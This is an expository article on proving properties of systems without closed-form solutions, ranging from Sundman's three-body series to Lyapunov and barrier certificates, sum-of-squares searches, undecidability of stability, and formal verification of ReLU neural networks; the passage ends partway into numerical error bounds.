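# Proving safety without closed-form solutions: qualitative and exact analysis of neural networks

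## Closed forms, solutions and safety questions about neural networks

Researchers in neural network verification, a branch of computer science, try to prove mathematically that trained neural networks have certain properties. A typical goal is to prove that no small change to a photograph alters the label a network assigns to it, or that a network steering an aircraft never brings it too close to another one. Testing sample inputs cannot settle such questions because there are too many inputs to try. Mathematicians have long faced a similar problem with differential equations, most of which have no solution that can be written as a formula. They can still prove that solutions stay bounded, settle down or never enter a given region, and they compute approximations with proved limits on the error. Whether safety proofs about networks can follow the same approach depends first on what counts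 as a formula and which facts about a network lack one.

### Differential equations and closed forms

A differential equation specifies how a system's state changes at each moment, given its present state. In the equation x′ = −x, for example, x is a quantity and x′ is its rate of change, so the quantity shrinks at a rate equal to its present size. A solution is a function of time that satisfies the equation at every moment. If x starts at 2, the solution is x(t) = 2e^(−t), as differentiation confirms. A trajectory is the path of states that the system follows from one starting state. The trajectory from 2 approaches 0 but never reaches it. A system that starts at 0 stays there, so 0 is called an equilibrium. When the state consists of several numbers, such as the position and speed of a planet, the trajectory is a curve in a space with that many dimensions.

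The expression 2e^(−t) is a closed form, meaning a finite formula built from an agreed list of functions and operations. The list usually consists of arithmetic, roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions, whose combinations are called elementary functions. With that list, the equation y′ = y² + 1, where y is a function of x, has a closed-form solution. Dividing by y² + 1 and integrating gives y = tan(x + c) for a constant c. The equation y′ = y² + x² has no closed-form solution. Both equations belong to the family y′ = ay² + bx^α, and the *Memoir on Integration of Ordinary Differential Equations by Quadrature* (2011) recounts its history. The equation can be integrated directly when α is 0 or −2. Riccati and Daniel Bernoulli independently found two infinite series of further exponents, among them −4, −8/3 and −4/3, which a change of variables reduces to the case α = 0. Liouville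 proved in 1841 that no other exponents give a closed-form solution, which rules out y′ = y² + x², where α = 2.

Since there are infinitely many candidate formulas, a proof that none of them works has to proceed by some kind of descent. *On solvability of linear differential equations in finite terms* (2024) gives one step of such a descent for Riccati equations, in which the unknown u appears as u′ and u². Suppose that the equation has no solution within some set of functions, and add a new exponential y to the set, so that y′ = y. A solution in the larger set would be an expression R(y). If R has a value at y = 0, then R(0) is a solution in the old set, which contradicts the assumption. If R becomes infinite there, squaring doubles the order of the singularity while differentiating leaves it unchanged, so nothing in the equation can cancel the u² term and R(y) cannot be a solution. Kovacic's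 algorithm determines mechanically whether a second-order linear equation has a closed-form solution. *Rational S-functions for second order ODEs with non-Liouvillian first integrals* (2026) relies on it for the Airy equation w″ = xw, which has no closed-form solution even if the list of allowed functions includes integrals.

Whether a solution has a closed form depends on which functions are allowed. The solution of y′ = y² + x² with y(0) = 0 is y = x·J₃⸝₄(x²/2) / J₋₁⸝₄(x²/2), where the J's are Bessel functions, which physicists have used and tabulated since the nineteenth century. Borwein and Crandall (2010), in *Closed Forms*, would accept this as a closed form; they call the notion "community-varying and epoch-dependent". Tim Chow, in *What is a closed-form number?*, is much stricter. He admits only numbers built from arithmetic, exp and log, and leaves out most algebraic functions because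 he thinks a closed form should be explicit. The number of operations allowed hardly matters, since according to *Inexpressibility in Exp-Minus-Log* (2026), the single operation E(x, y) = exp(x) − log(y), together with the number 1, generates every number Chow admits. For example, log(x) = E(1, E(E(1, x), 1)).

### What a formula is worth

People who ask for a formula usually want one of four things: the formula itself, a way to compute the quantity, an exact value instead of an approximation, or insight into how the quantity behaves. Borwein and Crandall give examples where some of these are available without the others. The period of a pendulum that swings widely has no elementary formula, and an encyclopedia entry they quote calls the expression for it insoluble. Yet two rounds of a transformation known to Gauss give the main component of that expression to five decimal places, and a third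 round gives ten digits. For one standard model of a star, they computed the radius to sixty decimal places without knowing any formula for it. The schoolbook pendulum formula 2π√(L/g) gives the wrong period for every real swing, but it clearly shows that the period grows with the square root of the length L.

The hard example is the three-body problem, the problem of finding the motion of three masses that attract one another by Newton's law of gravitation. Karl Sundman, a little-known Finnish astronomer, published a solution in convergent power series in 1912, after two papers in 1907 and 1909 that almost nobody noticed. Mathematicians of Poincaré's rank had thought such a solution impossible; *The dramatic episode of Sundman* (Barrow-Green, 2010) recounts the history. When two bodies collide, their speeds become infinite and a power series in time breaks down. As *Exposition of Sundman's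 Regularization of the Three Body Problem* (Yeomans, 1966) explains, Sundman replaced time with a variable in which the motion passes smoothly through a collision of two bodies, and then mapped all of time, past and future, into the interval from −1 to 1 of another variable, τ. Provided the system's angular momentum is not zero, the positions of the bodies and the time itself are power series in τ that converge for every moment. Qiu-Dong Wang did the same for any number of bodies in the 1990s, as *Majorant series for the N-body problem* describes.

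So the solution is exact and can in principle be used for computation. The astronomer Belorizky calculated how many terms this would take in a test case with a simple known answer, where the three bodies sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle and the coordinates are cos t and sin t. Yeomans reports that when the two lighter bodies each have 1/200 of the total mass, one correct decimal place at t = 1 requires more than 10^(8,000,000) terms. With three equal masses, it still requires more than 10^(80,000).

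The series for time, t = 2A(τ + τ³/3 + τ⁵/5 + …), shows why. In the first case A is below 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the sum in brackets must exceed ten million before t is close to 1. Because τ is less than 1, this sum grows more slowly than 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, which itself grows only like half the logarithm of the number of terms. Reaching ten million therefore takes about e^(20,000,000) terms. Birkhoff wrote in 1920 that Sundman's result solves the problem only in a highly artificial sense, and *An Old Galactic Result* (2014) sets out to explain why the problem is still considered open.

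Sundman's memoir also proves, without using series, a result that is easy to use: three bodies can all collide at one point only if their angular momentum c is zero. Let R measure the size of the triangle the bodies form, so that R = 0 means a triple collision. Sundman showed that the quantity H = R·(R′)² + KR + kc²/R, where K and k are constants and k is positive, cannot increase while R is shrinking. H therefore stays below some fixed value as the bodies approach a triple collision. But if c were not zero, the term kc²/R would grow without limit as R approached 0, and so would H, which is a contradiction.

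### What "qualitative" came to mean

Mathematicians now call an argument of that kind qualitative, though the word took nearly half a century to become standard. Tournès (2012), in *Diagrams in the theory of differential equations (eighteenth to nineteenth centuries)*, describes how the meaning of solving an equation had already changed once. Until about 1750 it meant constructing a curve, sometimes with an instrument that dragged a taut string across the paper. For Euler it meant finding an expression, most often an infinite series, and his treatise of 1768–69 has no diagrams on the subject. In 1881, Poincaré observed that known functions are not enough to solve most equations. He proposed to study the solutions directly, starting with what he called the qualitative part, the layout of all the solution curves together.

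Roque (2011), in *Stability of trajectories from Poincaré to Birkhoff*, finds that Poincaré mixed geometry with the older series methods and did not set "qualitative" against "quantitative". His test for the stability of a periodic motion still came from the series. In the 1890s, Lyapunov studied what happens to all the trajectories that start near an equilibrium. Levi-Civita studied the same question for periodic motions in the three-body problem and found some that passed the astronomers' series test even though neighbouring motions did not stay near them. Birkhoff explicitly distinguished formal from qualitative stability in *Dynamical Systems* (1927). A motion is formally stable if the coordinates have trigonometric series of the right kind. It is qualitatively stable if every motion that starts close enough to it stays close forever, which can be true even when nobody can write the series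 down.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, under *Qualitative theory of differential equations*, describes the field as the study of properties of solutions "without finding the solutions themselves". A qualitative property is a fact about how solutions behave, such as that they are bounded, are stable or never enter a region, which one can establish without having the solutions. The University of Waterloo lecture notes *Qualitative analysis* give the example of two species competing for food. People usually want to know whether the two can coexist, and whether a few extra animals would drive one of them to extinction, rather than the population at every instant.

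Qualitative results can contain exact numbers. Poincaré projected the solution curves of a differential equation in the plane onto a sphere and classified the exceptional points, where the equation does not determine a single direction. Infinitely many curves pass through a node, curves spiral around a focus, and only two pass through a saddle. He proved that nodes and focuses together outnumber saddles by exactly two.

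The equation y′ = y² + x² has no elementary solution, but comparing it with a solvable equation bounds the point where its solution with y(0) = 0 becomes infinite. For x up to a, the term x² is at most a², so y stays below the solution of y′ = y² + a², which is a·tan(ax). That is still finite at x = a if a² is less than π/2. Once x has passed a, the term x² is at least a², so y lies above a·tan(a(x − a)), which becomes infinite at x = a + π/(2a). The first argument works for every a below √(π/2), and setting a = √(π/2) in the second gives √(2π), so the solution becomes infinite somewhere between √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 and √(2π) ≈ 2.51. The true value is about 2.003.

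### A trained network is already a formula

A feedforward neural network turns an input, which is a list of numbers, into an output by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of numbers called weights, adds further numbers called biases, and applies a simple function to every entry. The commonest choice is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative entries by zero; the last layer usually omits it. With one hidden layer the whole network is

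f(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron, and a layer's width is the number of neurons in it. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

The network T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) has one input and two neurons, so it is small enough to follow by hand. A forward pass (one evaluation from input to output) at each input gives T(0.3) = 0.6 and T(0.8) = 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4. Between 0 and 1, the graph is a tent that rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1.

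Since max(z, 0) = (z + √(z²))/2, a ReLU network of any size is an elementary function, which is a closed form even by the traditional list. The network corresponds to the right-hand side of a differential equation: both are explicit, and the difficulty is working out what follows from them. Three quantities that matter for safety lack a usable formula: the worst output over a set of inputs, the average output over a distribution of inputs, and the long-run behaviour when the network's outputs affect its later inputs.

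The worst (largest) output of T over the inputs from 0 to 1 is 1. In principle, one can also write down the maximum for a large network. Every neuron is either active or at zero, and the network is linear for each pattern of active neurons, so the maximum is the largest of the maxima for the separate patterns. A network with 1,000 neurons has up to 2^1000 patterns, roughly 10^301. Many of them never occur, but the number that do can still be enormous. The expression is finite and exact but, like Sundman's series, has almost no practical use. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) treats the standard form of the safety question, which is whether any input in a given box around a data point produces an output in a given region of wrong outputs. The paper proves that this question is NP-complete, which means as hard as any problem whose yes-answers are quick to check, even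 when no layer has more than four neurons.

The average output is an integral. For T, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is the area under the tent, ½. For a network that takes images, the integral runs over many thousands of dimensions and is split along the edges of the network's linear pieces. Random sampling often gives a good estimate. If 1,000 random inputs all pass a test, the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Sampling cannot rule out a bad worst case, because the inputs it missed may still come up, through an adversary or bad luck.

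The third quantity arises in a closed loop, a system in which the network's output changes the situation that becomes its next input. In the simplest loop, the output is itself the next input, so x, T(x), T(T(x)), ... form a trajectory in discrete steps. A trajectory that starts at 2/3 stays there. One that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.4 and then alternates between 0.8 and 0.4 forever. One that starts at 2/7 repeats every three steps. The distance between two nearby trajectories doubles at each step as long as both are on the same side of ½, so an error in the twelfth decimal place can make a prediction useless after about forty steps.

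The worst-case difficulty of deciding whether a trajectory reaches a given region depends on how many steps are allowed. For any computer program, Bournez and colleagues construct a network of width four that carries out the program step by step when applied repeatedly, with the program's memory stored in the digits of the network's inputs. Deciding whether a trajectory ever reaches a region therefore includes deciding whether a program ever halts. When the number of steps is limited, the question is NP-complete if difficulty is measured against the number of steps itself. It is NEXP-complete if difficulty is measured against the number of digits needed to write that number, and then provably no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. With no limit on the steps, the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The same results hold for discrete-time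 versions of neural ODEs, which are differential equations with a network as the right-hand side. These theorems concern the hardest networks of a given shape, which are built for the purpose, and a network trained to hold an aircraft level may be far easier to analyse. Bournez and colleagues suggest restricting the dynamics or the parameters to obtain tractable cases.

### Certificates

An undecidable question can have easy instances, and the loop built from T is one. If x is between 0 and 1, then so is T(x), so a trajectory that starts in this interval never leaves it, however erratically it moves within it. This is a safety property, a statement that a system never reaches a specified set of unsafe states or outputs. Here the unsafe states are the numbers below 0 and above 1. The interval and the inequality 0 ≤ T(x) ≤ 1 together form a certificate for this property. A certificate is something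 that can be checked to prove a stated property.

Some certificates are functions of the state, such as Sundman's H and the Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates of control theory. Others are bounds on a network's outputs, or records of a proof that a computer can check line by line. Finding any of these certificates may take luck, a lot of computation or another neural network, but the search doesn't have to be trustworthy as long as the check is. Certificates are needed to show that a network satisfies a property on all of the infinitely many inputs in a box, whereas one bad input and a single forward pass are enough to show that it doesn't.

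Methods that look for such arguments can be judged on soundness and completeness. A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Declaring a network safe after testing a million inputs is unsound, and testing more inputs doesn't change that. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A method is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. Bournez and colleagues list Reluplex, Marabou and α,β-CROWN among the complete verifiers for ReLU networks over a box of inputs, though these can take a long time to run. For closed loops with no time limit, their undecidability theorem rules out any method that is both sound and complete, so any sound method will leave some networks unsettled.

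## Proving how a system behaves without solving its equations

A weight on a frictionless spring obeys x″ = −x, in units where the mass and the spring's stiffness are both 1. Here x is the displacement from the rest position, v = x′ is the velocity, and x″ is the acceleration. The energy E = v²/2 + x²/2 changes at the rate vv′ + xx′ = −vx + xv = 0, so it stays constant. Since x²/2 is never more than E, the weight stays within √(2E) of the rest position. If it starts at x = 3 with velocity 4, then E = 12.5 and the distance never exceeds 5.

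This equation has a closed-form solution in terms of sin t and cos t, but the argument doesn't use it. The argument works equally well for a spring with x″ = −x³, whose solutions are not elementary functions. The energy is then v²/2 + x⁴/4, and the same starting position and velocity give a limit of about 3.26.

### Lyapunov functions

In his 1892 doctoral dissertation, Lyapunov showed that the same argument can work with functions of the state other than energy. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) gives the modern form of his conditions. Let the system be x′ = f(x), where x now stands for the whole list of state variables, and let V be a function of the state. Along a trajectory, V changes at the rate V̇ = ∇V · f, which is the slope of V in each variable times that variable's rate of change, summed over all the variables. We can calculate this rate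 without knowing the trajectory, because the equation gives us f.

Suppose the system has an equilibrium at 0. The equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that trajectories starting within δ of 0 stay within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if nearby trajectories also approach 0, and globally asymptotically stable if it is stable and every trajectory approaches 0.

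The equilibrium at 0 is stable if V(0) = 0, V is positive everywhere else and V̇ ≤ 0. For any distance ε, let m be the smallest value of V on the sphere of radius ε around 0, which is positive. Because V is continuous and V(0) = 0, V is below m everywhere within some smaller distance δ of 0. A trajectory that starts within δ never reaches the sphere, because V would have to increase to at least m and V̇ ≤ 0 prevents V from increasing.

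If V̇ is strictly negative except at 0, nearby trajectories also approach 0. Along such a trajectory, V keeps falling and levels off at some value L. L must be 0, because if it were positive, the trajectory would stay in a bounded region away from 0, where V̇ is below some fixed negative number, and V would eventually drop below L. The argument extends to every starting state if V also grows without limit in all directions. Otherwise, a trajectory could run off to infinity while V kept falling.

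### Barrier certificates

Stability concerns an equilibrium, whereas a safety property concerns a set that trajectories must never enter. For this purpose Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, introduced barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every possible starting state
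- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- Ḃ = ∇B · f ≤ 0 at every state

A trajectory starts with B at or below zero, and B never increases along it, so B never becomes positive. Since B is positive in every unsafe state, the trajectory never reaches one. This result holds for all time and doesn't require computing the set of states that the system can reach, an advantage that Prajna and Jadbabaie (2007) emphasise in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. If a disturbance such as wind affects the system, the condition on Ḃ has to hold for every disturbance within the assumed range.

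Requiring Ḃ ≤ 0 only on the surface B = 0, rather than everywhere, does not guarantee safety, even though a trajectory has to cross that surface to become unsafe. Prajna's counterexample is x′ = 1, a point moving steadily to the right, with starting states up to −1 and unsafe states from 1 onwards. The function B = x³ is negative at the starting states and positive at the unsafe ones. Its rate of change is 3x², which is 0 at x = 0, the only place where B = 0, so the condition holds and yet the point reaches the unsafe set. The strict condition Ḃ < 0 is sufficient on the surface alone, because at the last moment with B = 0 before B turned positive, its rate of change could not be negative.

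The strict surface condition admits more certificates but makes them harder to find. When Ḃ ≤ 0 has to hold everywhere, the average of two certificates is also a certificate, so the certificates form a convex set that standard optimisation methods can search. The certificates allowed by the surface condition do not form a convex set. Prajna therefore used a procedure that alternates between solving for two sets of unknowns, and applied it to a three-variable system whose controller switches on and off. When Ḃ ≤ 0 was required everywhere, the procedure proved safety for disturbances of up to 0.005. Two further rounds with the surface condition raised this limit to the target of 1.

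### A damped pendulum

The equation θ″ = −sin θ − 0.1θ′ describes a pendulum with a little friction, where θ is the angle from the lowest position and ω = θ′ is the angular velocity. The upright position is θ = π. The energy is E = ω²/2 + 1 − cos θ, and it changes at the rate

dE/dt = ω(−sin θ − 0.1ω) + ω sin θ = −0.1ω² ≤ 0.

In the upright position 1 − cos θ is 2, so E is at least 2 there. A pendulum that starts with E below 2 therefore never reaches that position. One that starts at θ = 1, ω = 1 has energy 0.5 + 1 − cos 1 ≈ 0.96. The function B = E − 1 is a barrier certificate for this start because it is negative at the start, at least 1 in the upright position, and never increases. The energy also limits the swing, since 1 − cos θ can't exceed about 0.96. The angle therefore never exceeds about 1.53 radians, just short of horizontal.

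Energy alone does not satisfy the strict Lyapunov condition, because dE/dt is zero at the end of each swing, when ω = 0. Adding a small extra term repairs this. Let V = E + 0.05 ω sin θ. Differentiating gives

dV/dt = −0.1ω² + 0.05(ω² cos θ − sin²θ − 0.1 ω sin θ),

which is at most −0.0475(ω² + sin²θ). V also stays within 5 per cent of E. For the start θ = 1, ω = 1, these inequalities imply that V falls at a rate of at least 4.7 per cent of its current value per unit of time. By time 100 the swing is below 0.14 radians, or about 8 degrees.

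The bound from V shows that the pendulum is within 1.23 radians of its lowest position at time 10, but nothing above determines which side it is on or which way it is moving. To find its position, we have to compute an approximation to the trajectory.

A certificate can also fail to cover starts that are safe. Suppose a pendulum starts at the bottom with E between 2 and 2.4. To reach the top, it would need an energy of at least 2 all the way up, and so a speed of at least 2 cos(θ/2) at each angle θ. Friction would then remove at least 0.4 of its energy, which is 0.1 times the integral of 2 cos(θ/2) from 0 to π. The pendulum starts with less than 0.4 above the required 2, so E falls below 2 before it reaches the top, and it turns back. This start is therefore safe, even though it fails the test "E is below 2".

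### Checking a certificate and finding one

For the pendulum, checking the energy took one line of calculus, but finding it took knowledge of mechanics, and finding the extra term in V took some trial and error. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) describes how this generally holds for barrier certificates, since a computer can often check a proposed certificate efficiently, while finding one is much harder.

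When f is a polynomial, it is natural to look for a polynomial V. The conditions then require certain polynomials to be nonnegative everywhere. Deciding this is NP-hard even for polynomials of degree four, so researchers instead require each polynomial to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is stricter but easier to test. A sum of squares cannot be negative, and anyone can check the decomposition by multiplying it out.

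The system x′ = −x + y, y′ = −x − y³ is small enough to work through by hand. We can try V = ax² + by² with unknown a and b, which gives −V̇ = 2ax² − 2(a − b)xy + 2by⁴. This has to be a sum of squares, so a must equal b, because there is no y² term to balance the xy term. Setting a = b = 1 gives −V̇ = 2x² + 2y⁴, which is a sum of squares, so V = x² + y² proves that every trajectory approaches 0.

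A computer does the same for larger problems by writing the polynomial as ZᵀQZ, where Z is a list of monomials such as x, y and y², and Q is a symmetric table of numbers. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀQz is at least zero for every list of numbers z. The unknown coefficients of V enter Q linearly, so finding values that make Q positive semidefinite is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that has efficient algorithms.

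Prajna applied the method to x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂. The starting states form a disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0), and the unsafe states form a disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1). The starting disc contains an unstable equilibrium, and trajectories can stay near it for arbitrarily long. Following trajectories for any finite time therefore cannot determine exactly whether they all avoid the unsafe disc. The search found a barrier certificate of degree four, and a six-by-six matrix Q proves that the certificate's value never increases along trajectories. Prajna also reports applying the method successfully to a NASA life-support system with six operating modes and ten continuous variables.

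The search can fail for two reasons. First, some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. Hilbert proved this in 1888, and Motzkin gave the first explicit example, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, nearly 80 years later. Second, the degree may be too low. Ahmadi and Parrilo give a two-variable system of degree seven for which the search finds nothing of degree 2, 4 or 6 but succeeds at degree 8. They could prove that this system has no Lyapunov function of lower degree because a polynomial in two variables whose terms all have the same degree is nonnegative exactly when it is a sum of squares.

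Raising the degree requires much more computation. For a cubic system with n variables and a Lyapunov function of degree 2d, the size of the optimisation problem grows like the binomial coefficient C(n + d, d + 1). With ten variables, this coefficient rises from 220 at degree 4 to 2,002 at degree 8. With a hundred variables, it rises from 171,700 to about 92 million. The solvers also work with rounded numbers, and Abate and colleagues warn that the resulting certificates can be numerically sensitive and unsound, so they are worth checking exactly afterwards. Some newer tools use a neural network as the candidate certificate and check it with a separate solver.

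### Bounding a probability instead

Random noise may be able to push a system's state arbitrarily far, in which case a worst-case analysis will find the system unsafe however unlikely an accident is. Prajna's stochastic barrier certificates instead give an upper bound, γ, on the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set. The certificate is a function B that must be nonnegative everywhere, at least 1 on the unsafe set and at most γ on the starting set, and its expected value must never increase. For a single variable with x′ = f(x) plus noise of strength σ, the last condition is B′f + ½σ²B″ ≤ 0. The second term appears because random jolts in both directions raise the average of a function that curves upwards.

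The probability of reaching the unsafe set is then at most γ. If we stop the system when it first enters that set, the expected value of B is still at most γ. This expected value is also at least the probability of reaching the unsafe set, because B is at least 1 there and never negative elsewhere.

In the simplest example, x moves randomly between 0 and 1 with no drift and stops when it reaches either end. The unsafe state is 1. The function B = x satisfies all the conditions. When x starts at 0.2, B gives an upper bound of 0.2 on the probability of reaching 1, which is also the exact probability.

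In more complicated cases the bound depends on how large a certificate one can afford. Prajna considered a damped spring with an additional cubic pull and random jolts, x″ = −x − x′ − 0.5x³ plus noise. It starts near x = −2 almost at rest, and the unsafe states are those with a velocity of 2.25 or more. The calculation stops when the state comes within 0.5 of equilibrium or leaves a surrounding box. Without noise the system is safe. With noise, Prajna obtained these bounds on the probability of an unsafe velocity:

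| Noise strength σ | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 | Degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.847 | 0.792 | 0.771 |
| 0.25 | 0.848 | 0.616 | 0.472 | 0.412 |
| 0.1 | 0.824 | 0.450 | 0.257 | 0.157 |

Every number in the table is a valid upper bound on the risk, but a high bound does not show that the risk is high, and a bound of 1 gives no information. For σ = 0.1, the bound falls from 0.824 to 0.157 while the system stays the same, so most of the 0.824 was due to the limits of degree-four polynomials.

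### Does a certificate always exist?

Converse theorems, proved in the mid-twentieth century, show that every stable system has a Lyapunov function in some very broad class of functions. Ahmadi and Parrilo point out that, outside simple classes such as linear systems, these theorems give little practical help in finding one. A typical construction defines V(x) by integrating some measure of distance from the equilibrium along the whole future trajectory from x. For x′ = −x, the trajectory is xe^(−t), and integrating its square over all future time gives V = x²/2. For a system nobody can solve, this construction defines V in terms of the unknown trajectories that the method was supposed to avoid.

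Prajna also proved a converse theorem for barrier certificates. A safe system has a barrier certificate if the sets involved are closed and bounded and some function strictly decreases along all trajectories in the region. The last condition fails in any region that contains an equilibrium or a repeating trajectory, so the theorem doesn't cover the frictionless spring, even though energy is a valid certificate for it.

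One cannot simply drop the proviso. *Characterization of Safety and Conditional Invariance for Nonlinear Systems* (Maghenem and Sanfelice, 2019) argues this with a system in the plane. The system's trajectories include infinitely many circles around an equilibrium, with radii shrinking to zero. Between neighbouring circles, trajectories spiral outwards from the inner one to the outer one. Suppose the only starting state is the equilibrium and every other state is unsafe. The system is safe because it stays at the equilibrium. But a continuous barrier function that never increases along trajectories cannot be larger on an outer circle than on an inner one. Since the inner circles shrink to the equilibrium, the function cannot be larger on any circle than at the equilibrium, so it cannot separate the starting state from the unsafe states. (The growth law r′ = r² sin²(1/r) produces these trajectories.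 The paper prints it without the square on the sine, which would make trajectories spiral inwards in every second ring.) The paper also shows that, under mild conditions on the equation, every safe system has a barrier function that depends on time as well as state.

### Stable systems with no polynomial certificate

A sum-of-squares search needs a polynomial, and existence in some broad class of functions does not provide one. Ahmadi and Parrilo present a very simple system, found with Miroslav Krstic:

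x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y.

Every trajectory approaches 0, and V = ln(1 + x²) + y² is a Lyapunov function that proves it. No polynomial Lyapunov function can prove this. The proof in *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) compares a candidate's values at two points on a trajectory. The system's explicit solution shows that a trajectory starting at (k, k) passes through (e^(k−1), 1) at time ln k. From (10, 10), for example, it reaches about (8,103, 1) before returning. A Lyapunov function would have to be smaller at the second point than at the first. But when k is large, a polynomial V that grows in all directions is larger at the second point, because it is at least proportional to e^(k−1) there and grows only like a power of k at the first.

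This counterexample depends on the system's behavior far from the equilibrium at 0. Near the equilibrium, the system is almost linear and has a quadratic Lyapunov function. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) gives a degree-seven system in the plane that has no polynomial Lyapunov function even close to its equilibrium.

Stable homogeneous systems might still always have polynomial Lyapunov functions. In a homogeneous system, every term has the same total degree, so behaviour on the unit sphere determines behaviour everywhere, including far from the origin. *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) conjectured that these functions always exist, but proved that the degree required can be arbitrarily high even for cubic systems in the plane.

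The conjecture is false. In July 2026, Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, gave a counterexample with integer coefficients and a computer-checked proof:

x′ = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³, y′ = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³.

The system is easier to understand in terms of the distance r from the origin and the angle θ, where it becomes r′ = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ) and θ′ = r². The state circles the origin, moving outwards in some directions and inwards in others. Over a full turn, r shrinks by a factor of e^(2π), about 535. The function H = r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) cancels the in-and-out motion exactly and satisfies Ḣ = −2r²H, so it is a Lyapunov function. At a fixed distance from the origin, though, H varies by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, depending on direction.

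Liu and Fitzsimmons use Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly a function on the circle oscillates at a given frequency, to rule out polynomials of every degree at once. Suppose P is a homogeneous polynomial Lyapunov function of degree 2N, with values p(θ) on the unit circle, and let g = p′/(2Np). The condition Ṗ ≤ 0 then implies that w = 1 − 5 cos 2θ − g is never negative. Since w is also 1 on average over the circle, its coefficient at frequency 2 has size at most 1. The same coefficient of g has size less than 1, whatever the degree of P. The two coefficients therefore sum to a number of size less than 2. But w + g = 1 − 5 cos 2θ, whose coefficient at frequency 2 has size 5/2, so no such P exists.

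The system does have a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of polynomials: (x² + y²)·((x² − xy + y²)/(x² + xy + y²))⁵. A search through such ratios would therefore succeed where a search through polynomials alone fails. Ahmadi and El Khadir had proved that every stable homogeneous polynomial system has a Lyapunov function of this kind.

### How hard stability is to decide

For a linear system x′ = Ax, solving one set of linear equations, AᵀP + PA = −I, either yields a quadratic Lyapunov function xᵀPx or shows that the system is not asymptotically stable. The computation grows roughly as the cube of the number of variables. The same test often determines how a nonlinear system behaves near an equilibrium. For example, the damped pendulum behaves like θ″ = −θ − 0.1θ′ near its lowest position, and this linear system is asymptotically stable. The test is inconclusive when the linear part neither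 pulls trajectories in nor pushes them out, because stability then depends on the higher-order terms.

Ahmadi and Parrilo proved that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard, even for homogeneous cubic systems. Their proof converts a logic puzzle into a polynomial V. For each yes-or-no unknown xᵢ, V includes the term xᵢ²(1 − xᵢ)², which is zero only at 0 and 1. For each rule of the form "exactly one of x₁, x₃ and x₄ is 1", it includes (x₁ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)², which is zero only when the rule holds. The sum of these terms is positive everywhere exactly when the puzzle has no solution. They then use one additional variable to give every term degree four, so that the origin is the only zero of V exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The system x′ = −∇V moves in the direction that decreases V fastest. If V has another zero, that point is a minimum, so a trajectory starting there stays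 there instead of approaching the origin. Variants of the proof show that it is also NP-hard to decide whether trajectories remain bounded, whether they ever leave a ball, and whether those that start near an equilibrium avoid a given obstacle.

In the 1970s Vladimir Arnold asked whether any algorithm can decide stability for polynomial systems with rational coefficients, and he later conjectured that none exists when the degree and the number of variables are high enough. Korda proved the conjecture in September 2026 in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*. Korda had help from AI systems, and the proof of the main theorem is computer-checked. For any input to a fixed computer program, Korda constructs a polynomial system whose equilibrium is stable exactly when the program halts on that input. The system simulates the program for a limited number of steps, then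 restarts with a higher limit if the program hasn't halted. Each restart pushes the state farther from the equilibrium. If the program halts after T steps, there are at most T restarts, so the total push is bounded. If it never halts, the restarts continue forever, and some trajectories that start arbitrarily close to the equilibrium travel far away.

Korda's construction works with as few as five variables. The cases of three and four variables remain open, and Korda shows that an algorithm exists for homogeneous systems in two variables.

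Weeks later, *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) proved the corresponding result for global asymptotic stability. It holds for homogeneous systems of every odd degree from three upwards, given enough variables. The paper also describes a procedure that confirms every stable case. By the theorem of Ahmadi and El Khadir, a stable system has a certificate that is a ratio of polynomials, and for each fixed degree an algorithm due to Tarski decides whether one exists. The procedure tries each degree in turn and stops at the first one with a certificate, so it runs forever on an unstable system. No formula or program can compute a bound on the required degree from the coefficients, because one could then decide stability by searching up to that bound and declaring the system unstable if no certificate was found.

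## Numerical solutions with proved error bounds

The Lyapunov function for the damped pendulum limits its swing at time 10, but we have to compute the motion numerically to find the pendulum's position at that time. The simplest way is Euler's method. We treat the state's rate of change as constant for a short time h, update the state, then calculate the new rate and repeat. For x′ = −x with x(0) = 1, one step of h = 0.1 gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, while the true value is e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.9048.

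Many programs also estimate the error by solving the equation twice. Two steps of 0.05 give 0.95² = 0.9025. Halving the step roughly halves the error of Euler's method, so the remaining error should be about the difference between the two answers, 0.0025. The actual error is 0.0023.

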